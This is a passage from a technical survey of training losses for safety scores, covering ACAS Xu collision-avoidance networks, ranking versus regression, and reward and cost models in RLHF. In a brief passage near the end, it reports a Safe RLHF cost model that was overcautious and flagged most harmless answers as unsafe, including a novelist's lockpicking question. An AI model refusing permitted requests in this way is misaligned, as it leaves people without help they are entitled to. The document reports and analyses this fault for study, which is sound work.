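They kept squared error but made some errors more expensive. The network pays extra for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, since these are the errors that can change the choice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the formula for a later version, where $e$ is the predicted score minus the true one, $K$ is the number of advisories and $c=40$:

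| Advisory | Predicted score too low | Predicted score too high |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | $c(K-1)(e^2+\lvert e\rvert)$ | $e^2$ |
| Any other | $e^2$ | $c(e^2+\lvert e\rvert)$ |

The factor $K-1$ compensates for there being only one best advisory among $K$. The term $\lvert e\rvert$, a later addition to the 2018 loss, keeps the slope away from zero when errors are small, which $e^2$ alone does not. With five advisories, scoring the best one too low by 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.3, while scoring it too high by 0.02 gives 0.0004. The loss is zero if the network fits every score exactly, so the targets are still the table's values. In the 2018 work, the network kept 90–94% of turning advisories with the asymmetric loss, a higher share than without it.

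### Gaps that became too wide

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the first large network had near mid-air collisions in 1.272 of every 10,000, compared with 1.546 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network interpolating smoothly between the table's entries. But the network took 50 times as long to compute an advisory. They solved this by replacing it with 45 small networks, each for one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft would reach the same altitude. They had also revised the table, because the original tended to interrupt an alert by declaring the aircraft clear too early. They compared the small networks with the revised table in 10 million encounters.

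| System | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Turn direction reversed | Alert interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First network array | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After removing a jump from the training data | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After also correcting for costs added in flight | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

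The first array had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that the table applied to "clear of conflict" when the aircraft were due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty made the score drop abruptly by about 15 points at the edge of a narrow band, and a small network fits such jumps badly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula, which made the scores more accurate everywhere.

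The other cause was the asymmetric loss. Before the system chooses an advisory, it subtracts penalties from the scores. After a strong turn, it lowers the scores of weak turns and of "clear of conflict", so that the aircraft doesn't stop turning too soon. These penalties have the intended effect only if the gaps between the scores are right. Suppose the table gives a weak turn −1.0 and a strong turn −1.5. A penalty of 0.8 lowers the weak turn to −1.8, so the strong turn now scores higher. The asymmetric loss stays small when the network raises the best score and lowers the others, so the network might predict −0.7 and −1.8. After the same penalty, the weak turn has −1.5 and still scores higher. The network had the right order and errors of only 0.3, but the designers could no longer use the penalties to tune the system.

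Julian and colleagues fixed this by first applying the costs to the table, then using the advisory that came out best as the "best" in the loss. The final array's near-collision rate is slightly below the table's, at 1.451 versus 1.472 per 10,000 encounters, but that difference means little. In 10 million encounters, these rates correspond to 1,451 and 1,472 events, and chance alone moves such counts by about 38. The final networks still reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often than the table.

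A purely pairwise loss would have been more prone to this fault, because the table's order contains no noise and nothing would have limited the gaps between scores. A test that only counts how often the network picks the table's best advisory also does not reveal the fault. Julian and colleagues traced it only after simulating the complete system and finding more reversals than they expected.

### What verification added

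Simulations cover only a finite number of encounters. Julian and Kochenderfer tried to prove safety for all encounters, using two simplified open-source systems modelled on the ACAS X family, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. Networks trained with the asymmetric loss kept 94.9% and 97.9% of the advisories in the tables.

The proof divides all possible situations into small cells. For each cell, a verification program finds every advisory the network could give inside it. The method then calculates which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeats this until it finds a near-collision or no new cells appear. Each step includes everything that could really happen, and possibly more, so finding no near-collision proves the system safe under the assumed limits on how the aircraft move. A near-collision found this way may not be real, because the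 cells may be too coarse.

Both systems passed under tight limits. The vertical system still passed when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. If the pilot could take three seconds to respond, near-collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Forbidding a second reversal removed them, and penalties added in flight can impose this kind of rule. The turning system failed the proof with position errors of up to 5%, because in many cells it could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest repairing this too by penalising reversals, either in the table or in flight. Such repairs again depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Some of the failures were also unrelated to how well the network reproduces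 the table, so matching more of the table's advisories would not have prevented them.

### Ranking and regression on the same labels

A few recent studies train the same model twice on the same numerical labels, once to match the values and once to match the order. *Prompt-Conditioned FiLM and Multi-Scale Fusion on MedSigLIP for Low-Dose CT Quality Assessment* (Demiroglu, Unal and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that scores the quality of CT scans taken with little radiation. Radiologists had rated 1,000 training images and 300 test images from 0 to 4.

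| Loss | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.9411 | 0.9425 | 0.8044 |
| Pairwise logistic | 0.9575 | 0.9561 | 0.8301 |

The pairwise loss did better on all three measures. If we ignore ties, the Kendall figures mean that the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 90.2% to 91.5%. But none of these measures would change if every score were half a point too high. Spearman and Kendall correlations depend only on order, and the Pearson correlation does not change under a shift or positive rescaling. The comparison therefore shows which loss orders the images better, but not which one a hospital should use to reject scans that score below 2.

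Demiroglu and colleagues trained five versions of the ranking model on different parts of the data and selected the one with the smallest absolute error, on the grounds that a ranking loss can overfit to relative orderings. They therefore used the labels' numerical values to select the model, even though the loss used only their order.

In offline design optimisation, the order of the designs is nearly all that matters. Engineers have a fixed set of past designs with measured scores and want a new design that scores higher, without running more experiments during the search. They train a model to predict the score, then search for the design that the model rates best. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) asked which measure of a model's accuracy predicts the quality of the design it leads to. They trained five existing kinds of model eight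 times each and tested them on high-scoring designs absent from the training data.

| Measure of accuracy | Robot design task | DNA sequence task |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.23 | −0.24 |
| Overlap of predicted and true top designs | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The numbers are rank correlations with the quality of the final design. The overlap measure is the share of the model's top $k$ designs that belong to the true top $k$, averaged over all $k$. Squared error was almost useless for predicting the final design's quality. This is strong evidence about how to test such a model, though it doesn't settle how to train one. Tan and colleagues then trained with ranking losses and outperformed twenty existing methods, but their main losses score a whole list at once instead of separate pairs.

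Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, offer a theoretical explanation. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest true gap between a near-optimal design and a clearly worse one. To put such a pair in the wrong order, the model's errors on the two designs must add up to at least $\gamma$, so at least one error is $\gamma/2$ or more. Errors that large can't be frequent if the mean squared error is small, and this gives

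$$P(\text{wrong order})\le\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\,(\text{mean squared error on good designs}+\text{mean squared error on worse ones})$$

With a mean squared error of 0.001 in both groups, the chance of a wrong order is at most 0.8% if the gap between scores, $\gamma$, is 1. If $\gamma=0.1$, the bound rises to 80%, which guarantees almost nothing. ACAS Xu had this problem because its two best advisories often had nearly equal scores. The corresponding bound for a ranking loss doesn't contain $\gamma$. Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking is better when the gap is small, provided that the model orders the training pairs well and these pairs are reasonably similar to the ones that matter.

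That conclusion rests on comparing two upper bounds, and a weak guarantee for regression doesn't prove that regression performs badly. The comparison is also uneven, because the bound for ranking includes a term for the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs and the final bound for regression doesn't, although a regression model faces the same mismatch. Lyu and colleagues identify this mismatch as the dominant source of error. A model can rank mediocre past designs perfectly and still be wrong about excellent ones, and beyond a certain distance from the data no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions. The same applies to a safety score for accidents much worse than any in the records.

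Ranking has had a similar success in quantum chemistry, where chemists approximate a molecule's energy by selecting the most important terms from an enormous sum. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank for Selected Configuration Interaction*, trained a network with the pairwise logistic loss to rank these terms. For nitrogen and carbon monoxide, the network used 55% as many terms as an earlier classifier to reach about the same energy. Its architecture was also new, and their tests suggest that the gain came from combining it with the ranking loss.

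Mistakes do little harm in both of these fields. Design optimisers commonly pick a batch of promising designs, such as 128, and measure each one, so a bad pick wastes one measurement. Nie and colleagues calculate the true importance of the selected terms afterwards and discard those that don't matter. A collision-avoidance system has no such check between the score and the manoeuvre, so its developers have less reason to accept scores that are correct only in their order.

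### A procedure for choosing

1. Train with squared error on the values first, and keep whole contexts out of training for testing. Measure how much the resulting decisions lose as well as how far the scores are from the labels. If the decisions are already good enough, a more complicated loss has little to offer.
2. If the system compares cases from different contexts or acts at a fixed threshold, keep the absolute values in the loss. Difference regression would discard the level of each context, which may be part of what the decision needs.
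3. If the system only chooses within a context, count how many contexts contain labels for the options that it has to tell apart. If there are enough, try difference regression and a mix of the two losses, and choose between them by how well they predict held-out differences. If there are almost none, stay with values or collect more labels.
4. If the wrong decisions come mainly from near-ties, put a higher penalty on errors that change the choice, or add a ranking term to the regression loss. Then compare the gaps between the model's scores with the gaps between the labels, and test the complete system with every cost, average and correction that it applies to the scores in use.
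5. Train on order alone if the labels' order is more trustworthy than their size, for example because each rater used a different scale, and the decision needs only an order. If it also needs a threshold, reserve some trustworthy labels for calibrating the score after training.

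## How comparisons lose the size of a harm

A comparison records which of two outcomes was worse but not how much worse. A model can therefore misrank an option that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, even if the comparisons are trustworthy and the model learns their ordering perfectly.

### A rare harm

Suppose a car is approaching a parked bus. It can pass at normal speed (option A) or slow down (option B). Option A causes no harm 99% of the time, but in the other 1% a pedestrian steps out and the harm is 1,000. Option B always causes a harm of 1 because of the delay. The average harm is 10 for A and 1 for B, so the car should slow down.

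A developer pairs recorded outcomes of A with recorded outcomes of B and labels the worse one in each pair. B is worse in 99% of the pairs, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$s_B-s_A=\log\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 4.6$$

and the car always passes at normal speed. More data would only make this gap more precise. The usual tests wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since the score orders 99% of the pairs correctly and its predicted winning probability is exactly right. If the accident did a harm of a million instead of 1,000, the score would stay the same.

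Weighting each pair by the size of the difference reverses the result. Pairs in which B is worse contribute $0.99\times 1=0.99$, and pairs in which A is worse contribute $0.01\times 999=9.99$. The learned gap is now $\log(9.99/0.99)\approx 2.3$ in the other direction, so the car slows down.

The problem disappears if judges compare the expected harm of the two manoeuvres instead of single outcomes, but they can't do this from a clip in which nothing happens.

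The problem also disappears if the harm varies in the same way for every option. If A's harm varied around 10 and B's around 1, with the same spread and shape, A would be worse in more than half of the pairs. The problem disappears, too, if all harms have the same size. If A leads to a collision with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$, and all collisions are equally bad, A is worse in a share $p_A(1-p_B)$ of the pairs and B in a share $p_B(1-p_A)$. The difference between these shares is $p_A-p_B$, so the comparisons give the right order. The problem therefore doesn't affect a score for the probability of a collision, but it can affect a score that should also reflect severity.

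### Which losses recover the order of the mean

Vanhems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CAIRO*, state general conditions for this. They consider losses that add up a weight $w$ for every pair the score puts in the wrong order:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(Y,Y')\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{wrong order}\}\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ and $Y'$ are the outcomes of two randomly drawn cases. With unlimited data, the score that minimises this loss puts cases in the same order as their average outcomes under the following conditions.

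| Weight on a pair | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 for every pair | The case with the higher average has the higher outcome more than half the time |
| Size of the difference, $\lvert Y-Y'\rvert$ | The average outcome is finite |
| Difference in rank among all outcomes | Each outcome is its average plus noise with the same distribution for every case |

For two given cases, the loss is lowest if the score puts the first above the second whenever the average of $w\cdot\text{sign}(Y-Y')$ is positive. If the weight is the size of the difference, $w=|Y-Y'|$, this product equals $Y-Y'$, so its average is the difference between the two average outcomes. In the bus example, the average is $9.99-0.99=9$, which matches the difference between the average outcomes, $10-1$.

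Rank weights don't help in that example. If the records contain equally many outcomes of both options, a harm of 1 is half the rank scale above a harm of 0, but a harm of 1,000 is only a quarter of the scale above a harm of 1. The pairs in which B is worse therefore contribute 0.49, and those in which A is worse contribute 0.003.

Weighting by size needs numerical labels, so a developer who has only comparisons can't use it. The loss in the theorem also changes in jumps, as regret does, so Vanhems and colleagues train on a weighted logistic loss instead, which can give a different order. Suppose the car has a third option, D, which always does a harm of 9.5, and the data compare all three options equally often. Training on the weighted logistic loss then gives A a score of 2.91 and D a score of 2.95, relative to 0 for B, so D is ranked as more dangerous even though A has the higher average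 harm. The two averages are close, so this mistake adds little harm, but difference regression on the same numbers would avoid it, because the gaps between its best scores exactly equal the gaps between the average harms.

Ranking losses have an advantage when extreme values are only noise. In one simulation with many extreme values, Vanhems and colleagues trained networks on ranking losses and then restored the scale. The typical error was 1.42 with equal weights and 1.45 with weights for size, compared with 1.88 for a network trained by squared error, though the last figure varied a lot between runs. With normally distributed noise, squared error did best. In all their simulated data, however, a case with a higher average also tends to have higher outcomes throughout, so equal weights satisfy the condition in the table. None of these tests includes a case like the parked bus, where the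 extreme value is the reason to avoid the option.

A wrong order is also permanent, because the second stage of CAIRO, which restores the scale, can only stretch or shrink the gaps.

### Judges with different stakes

Comparisons also lose the size of a harm when the harm depends on who is affected. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a question about painkillers by recommending one without a warning (P), recommending one with a long list of warnings (Q) or refusing to help (R). Three groups of users judge how harmful each response would be for them.

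| | Share of users | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to group 1 | 40% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Harm to group 2 | 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Harm to group 3, with kidney disease | 20% | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Average harm | | 10 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Borda count | | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Bradley–Terry score | | 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 |

An answer's Borda count is how often users judge it more harmful than another answer, averaged over the other answers. Only Group 3 considers P more harmful than Q or R, so P has a Borda count of 0.2. A model trained on the pooled comparisons ranks P as the least harmful answer, although P's average harm is by far the highest.

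Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons always ranks the options by their Borda counts, given unlimited data and a model that can give each option any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which means that the predicted and actual winning rates of each answer $y$ agree on average:

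$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\sigma(s(y)-s(z))\bigr]$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn answer. The right-hand side rises with $s(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The Borda count replaces each person's harm figures with their ranks. Group 3 ranks P as the worst of three answers whether its harm is 50 or 3. If the harm were 3, P's average harm would be only 0.6 and P really would be the least harmful answer, but every comparison would stay the same. No training method can distinguish these two populations from comparisons alone, so none can find the right answer for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. Squared-error regression on people's harm figures would recover the average, but a few people with extreme or exaggerated figures could dominate the result.

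If each person's choices are noisy in the Bradley–Terry way, the votes contain some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility is still lost when each person contributes one comparison. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ measure how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For every training method, there are populations in which the best achievable average utility is at least about $\beta/2$ times what the method achieves. With $\beta=10$, the method achieves at most about a fifth of the best possible average. For the ordinary reward-model approach, the ratio can be about twice as large when $\beta$ is large. These are worst cases, and a population with similar stakes would lose far less.

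Different stakes can also come from the instructions given to annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

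| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the two questions gave the harmful answer the higher score a quarter of the time. The researchers then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where annotators' judgements conflict. When they judged each answer by a value near the bottom of its range, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. This model could flag answer P as contested, but it still couldn't distinguish a harm of 50 from a harm of 3.

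### Trade-offs between prompts

Even a single judge with consistent views may need to report more than a ranking. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm trained only on which answer is better can always find the best language model that training can reach.

Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 answers a medical question better, and model 2 answers a request for a poem better. One developer cares more about the medical question, so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical comparison data. An algorithm given only this data must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they don't prefer.

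The result depends on training having to trade off some prompts against others. If training could produce a model that gave the best answer to every prompt, the order of answers within each prompt would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum found signs of real trade-offs when they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 test examples fell, but the loss rose on 27% of them.

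The developer needs a common unit across prompts, so that an improvement of 5 on one prompt counts as much as five improvements of 1 on others, but doesn't need to know the offsets. The same is true when a system adds up several hazard scores.

### Collecting the strength of preferences

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much money they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, then trained the language model on the results by difference regression.

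In their most direct test, annotators judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on order alone. The two methods favoured different models in only 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the annotator was indifferent in 12 of these, and that training on the amounts favoured the one the annotator preferred in 32 of the other 36. This is good evidence that the amounts reflect what the annotators care about, although the same people supplied both the amounts and the verdicts.

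The results of full training on these data are weaker.

| Measure | Order alone | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts did better where annotators cared more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But both models were close to chance on the unweighted measure and lost to GPT-4 in nearly all comparisons. In a simulation that used exact values from an existing reward model, training on the size of the differences gave a 50% higher average reward, but human annotators can't provide labels that exact.

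People state amounts unreliably, which is the usual objection to collecting them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. But random errors in the amounts average out over many labels, while collecting more comparisons never reveals the size of a harm. Systematic differences between people are harder to deal with. For example, a rich annotator may offer more money than a poor one for the same improvement.

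Dividing by each person's standard deviation corrects for wealth but also removes real differences in stakes. Doing this for the three groups of painkiller users changes the average harms to 0.44 for P, 1.31 for Q and 1.47 for R, so P is again the least harmful answer, as in the Borda count. Whitfill and Slocum want to learn one preference, the developer's, so they can treat a difference in spread between annotators as only a difference in how people use money. A developer who wants to protect a minority with high stakes can't make that assumption.

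Several methods require less from annotators. *ResponseRank* compares signals of preference strength, such as response times, only within one annotator's work or a similar grouping, so that a slow annotator doesn't appear to have weak preferences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces numbers with judgements about which of two preferences is stronger.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can recover the average preference of anonymous people who each make one choice. The proof assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a fixed limit in favour of one option. The evidence reaches the limit sooner when the preference is stronger, so a quick choice counts for more. The method requires everyone to have the same limit, which would not hold if a cautious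 person wanted more evidence before choosing.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers reduce graded judgements of preference strength to a simple choice. Meta trained Llama 2 with a loss that required a larger score gap for stronger preferences, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements.

### How the choice of pairs changes the score

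When comparisons don't determine the size of a harm, the score depends partly on which pairs the developer collects. Suppose 60% of judges find answer X more harmful than answer Y, so X gets the higher harm score. The developer then adds Z, a paraphrase of Y that every judge finds slightly milder. Since 60% of judges find X more harmful than each of the others, its Borda count, the average of its shares across the two comparisons, is 0.6. Only 40% find Y more harmful than X, but all of them find it more harmful than Z, so its Borda count is 0.7. Y now has the higher score, although nobody's opinion of X and Y has changed.

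Language models produce many such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer must decide which answers count as close.

Many developers also select pairs by quality. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model generates $N$ answers to a prompt and a judge picks the best one, which the developer pairs with a worse answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, where the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the same language model, the learned reward keeps the judge's order, but the gaps between its scores depend on $N$.

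Let $F(y)$ be the share of generated answers that are no better than $y$. For $y$ to be the best of $N$ answers, the other $N-1$ must all be worse, which has a probability of about $F(y)^{N-1}$ if each particular answer is rare. The gap between two answers is therefore about

$$s(y)-s(y')\approx (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

The reward gap between answers at the 90th and 45th percentiles of quality is 0.69 with $N=2$ and 10.4 with $N=16$. The gap between answers at the 2nd and 1st percentiles is the same for each $N$. If the answer at the 2nd percentile is merely rude and the one at the 1st explains how to poison someone, the reward model separates them by the same amount as a very good answer and a mediocre one.

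A larger $N$ widens the gap between two answers, which makes their order easier to learn, but it also concentrates the comparisons on a few top answers. Pukdee and colleagues found that a larger $N$ gave better accuracy when they had few pairs. With 131,072 pairs of synthetic data, however, $N=2$ did better than $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points. They saw no such reversal with real prompts, where 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. A large $N$ is therefore most useful when judgements are scarce and answers are easy to generate.

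For a safety score, the pairs also need to include poor answers. In a test of harmlessness, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often answers of different quality appeared in the training data. Accuracy improved most when they added answers from around the 15th percentile and fell substantially when they added answers from around the 85th. Their explanation is that answers of middling quality widen the learned gap between harmful and acceptable ones. A developer who keeps only a model's best answers for labelling may therefore get a score that is least reliable for the most harmful answers.

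## Giving a ranked score a zero point and a unit

A model trained on comparisons can put a chatbot's answers in the right order without showing which are safe enough to send. To set a threshold or limit the average harm, the developer has to add information that the comparisons lack. Four methods do this, and they differ in how many absolute labels they need and how much of the scale they restore.

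| Method | Absolute labels needed | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-or-unsafe labels alongside comparisons | One yes-or-no label per answer | A zero point for each prompt |
| A "none of these is acceptable" option | No separate labels, but one more option in each comparison | A zero point for each prompt, at the annotators' standard for that prompt |
| Calibration after ranking | Hundreds of numerical labels or outcomes, and thousands if danger is rare | A zero point and a unit, using one curve for all contexts |
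| Conformal threshold | Dangerous cases only: at least 19 for a 5% miss rate, at least 999 for 0.1% | A threshold |

### Safe-or-unsafe labels

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model for a chatbot's answers on two kinds of judgement. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then said which of two answers to the same prompt was more harmful. Let $C(y)$ be the harm score of answer $y$, and let $s_y$ be $+1$ if the label is "unsafe" and $-1$ if it is "safe". For a pair in which $w$ is more harmful than $l$, the loss is

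$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(w)-C(l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(w)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(l)\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two, the label terms, are small when unsafe answers score well above zero and safe answers score well below it. Adding 10 to every score leaves the pairwise term unchanged but raises the label term for a safe answer at −2 from 0.13 to 8, so the labels determine where zero falls on the scale.

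The label terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons, made against a hypothetical answer $y_0$ exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Its score is 0, so the chance that $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(y)-0)=\sigma(C(y))$. An "unsafe" label therefore counts as a comparison in which $y$ is more harmful, and a "safe" label as one in which $y_0$ is. Because $y_0$ has the same score for every prompt, the labels also determine the context offsets, which comparisons within a prompt do not determine.

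The score now has a meaningful zero, but its unit still reflects how reliably annotators judge. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a score of 2 means that 88% of annotators would call the answer unsafe, whether the harm is an insult or a death.

This matters because Dai and colleagues use the score in an average. They train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average of this score at or below a limit. If nine answers score −1 and one scores 8, the average is −0.1, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero although one answer in ten is unsafe. The developer can set a stricter limit, but the score would still reflect how much annotators agree rather than how harmful an answer is. A later data set, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), adds severity levels, which could supply some of the missing information.

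On held-out data from all three rounds, the cost model correctly ordered 70.4% of pairs and classified 85.8% of answers. The share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.1% for the original chatbot, a small model by today's standards, to 2.5% after the third round. When the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, the chatbot's harmlessness improved much less. Training on comparisons therefore seems to have given the cost model information that the labels alone did not.

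### Whether ranking can push a safe answer over the boundary

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. When two answers are both safe but one is slightly more harmful, the comparison pushes the more harmful answer's score up while its safe label pushes it down. Five answers to a prompt give five labels but ten comparisons.

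In their example, the safest answer has a fixed score of −0.9. Let $c$ be the score of the other safe answer. The part of the loss that depends on $c$ is $-2\log\sigma(c+0.9)-\log\sigma(-c)$, and it is lowest where

$$2\,\sigma\bigl(-(c+0.9)\bigr)=\sigma(c)$$

The solution is $c\approx 0.12$, where both sides are 0.53. The answer has a "safe" label and an unsafe score.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on holding the safest answer's score at −0.9. If both scores can move, the model can score the two answers −10 and −5, which satisfies the comparisons and both labels. With the same weights, this reduces the total loss from 1.71, at scores of −0.9 and 0.12, to 0.02. Moving the scores further apart brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, however many comparisons there are per label. This works whenever the judgements are consistent, that is, they form a single order with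 every safe answer below every unsafe one. Consistent comparisons and labels therefore conflict only if something constrains the scores, such as a bounded output, a strong penalty on large values, early stopping or a network too small to tell the answers apart.

*Safe RLHF* counts the labels differently from the example. Its loss includes both answers' labels in every pair, so if an answer appears in four pairs, its label counts four times. With one comparison per label, the equation becomes $\sigma(-(c+0.9))=\sigma(c)$, and $c$ is −0.45, which is safe. In general, a comparison with a safer answer then pulls the score only to the midpoint between that answer's score and the boundary. A developer who prefers to count each label once can give the labels more weight. In the example with two comparisons per label, multiplying the label term by 1.2 is enough to bring $c$ below zero.

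A second example from Pandit and colleagues reverses the order used in *Safe RLHF*, putting the safe answer first in the pairwise term instead of the more harmful one. This gives a high loss to a good pair of scores, −0.92 for the safe answer and 2.61 for the unsafe one. In the correct order, the same scores give a total loss of 0.44, of which the pairwise term contributes only 0.03.

They applied the *Safe RLHF* cost model to 1,000 answers from the *Safe RLHF* chatbot. It classified only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. One of the harmless answers it flagged told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. The cost model was far too cautious on these prompts, but its 85.8% accuracy on held-out data suggests that training it to rank had not generally overridden the safety labels. A more likely cause is that the new prompts differed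 from the training data, for example by using alarming words in harmless requests.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled answers. Human judges found the resulting chatbot more harmless than the *Safe RLHF* one in 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The researchers also changed the training data and how the chatbot's training penalises harm, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking term. A direct test would train two cost models on the same data, one with the ranking term and one without, and count the safe answers that each scores above zero.

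### A "none of these is acceptable" option

Instead of labelling every answer, annotators can have the option to reject all the answers they are comparing. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build a reward model on such choices, so a higher score here means a better answer. As in the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose by value plus random noise, but rejection is now one of the options. If answer $i$ has the value $u_i$ and rejection has the value $u_0$, the probabilities are

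$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_0}+\sum_j e^{u_j}},\qquad P(\text{none})=\frac{e^{u_0}}{e^{u_0}+\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The denominators cancel when one divides the first by the second, so

$$R_i=u_i-u_0=\log\frac{P(i)}{P(\text{none})}$$

If 60 of 100 annotators choose answer A, 10 choose B and 30 choose neither, then A scores $\log 2\approx 0.69$ and B scores $\log\frac13\approx -1.10$, so only A is acceptable. Ordinary comparisons would give only the gap of 1.79 between them.

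The zero point depends on the prompt because annotators may accept a mediocre poem but not a mediocre answer about a drug dose. A prompt-dependent zero point suits a system that must decide whether an answer is good enough for its prompt, but it is less suited to comparing the quality of a poem with that of medical advice.

The formula also assumes that the odds of choosing an answer over rejecting them all don't depend on which other answers are shown. Suppose the annotators see A next to a near-copy of itself instead of B, and the 60 votes for A split evenly between the two while 30 people still choose neither. A's score falls from 0.69 to 0, although A is as acceptable as before.

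Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing the data when annotators reject very often. Discarding half of the rejections doubles the odds in favour of every answer and raises every score by 0.69, so some unacceptable answers end up above zero. They treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs improvement. A very low rate means that the option to reject adds little information.

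#### Why the best of many answers can be a bad one

The zero point matters a great deal when a chatbot uses best-of-$N$ sampling. Suppose every possible answer to a difficult prompt is unacceptable, but the reward model mistakenly scores 5% of them above zero. With one answer, the chance of accepting a bad one is 5%. With 32 independent answers, it is $1-0.95^{32}$, or about 81%, because the system picks the highest-scoring answer and a single mistaken score above zero is enough. On easier prompts, sampling more answers also increases the chance of getting a good one.

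Rho and Lee measured this with a 270-million-parameter language model that continued film reviews. They counted a continuation as acceptable if an existing sentiment classifier labelled it positive. As $N$ rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen review improved, but the number of bad reviews the system accepted rose from 104 to 210.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold as $N$ grows. They collect scores on difficult prompts and find the share $F(0)$ of single answers that score below zero. For $N$ answers, they choose the threshold $\tau_N$ so that

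$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0)$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of scores below $\tau$. The best of $N$ answers to a difficult prompt then passes as rarely as a single answer did with a threshold of zero. If 95% of single answers score below zero, the threshold for 32 answers must exceed 99.84% of the scores.

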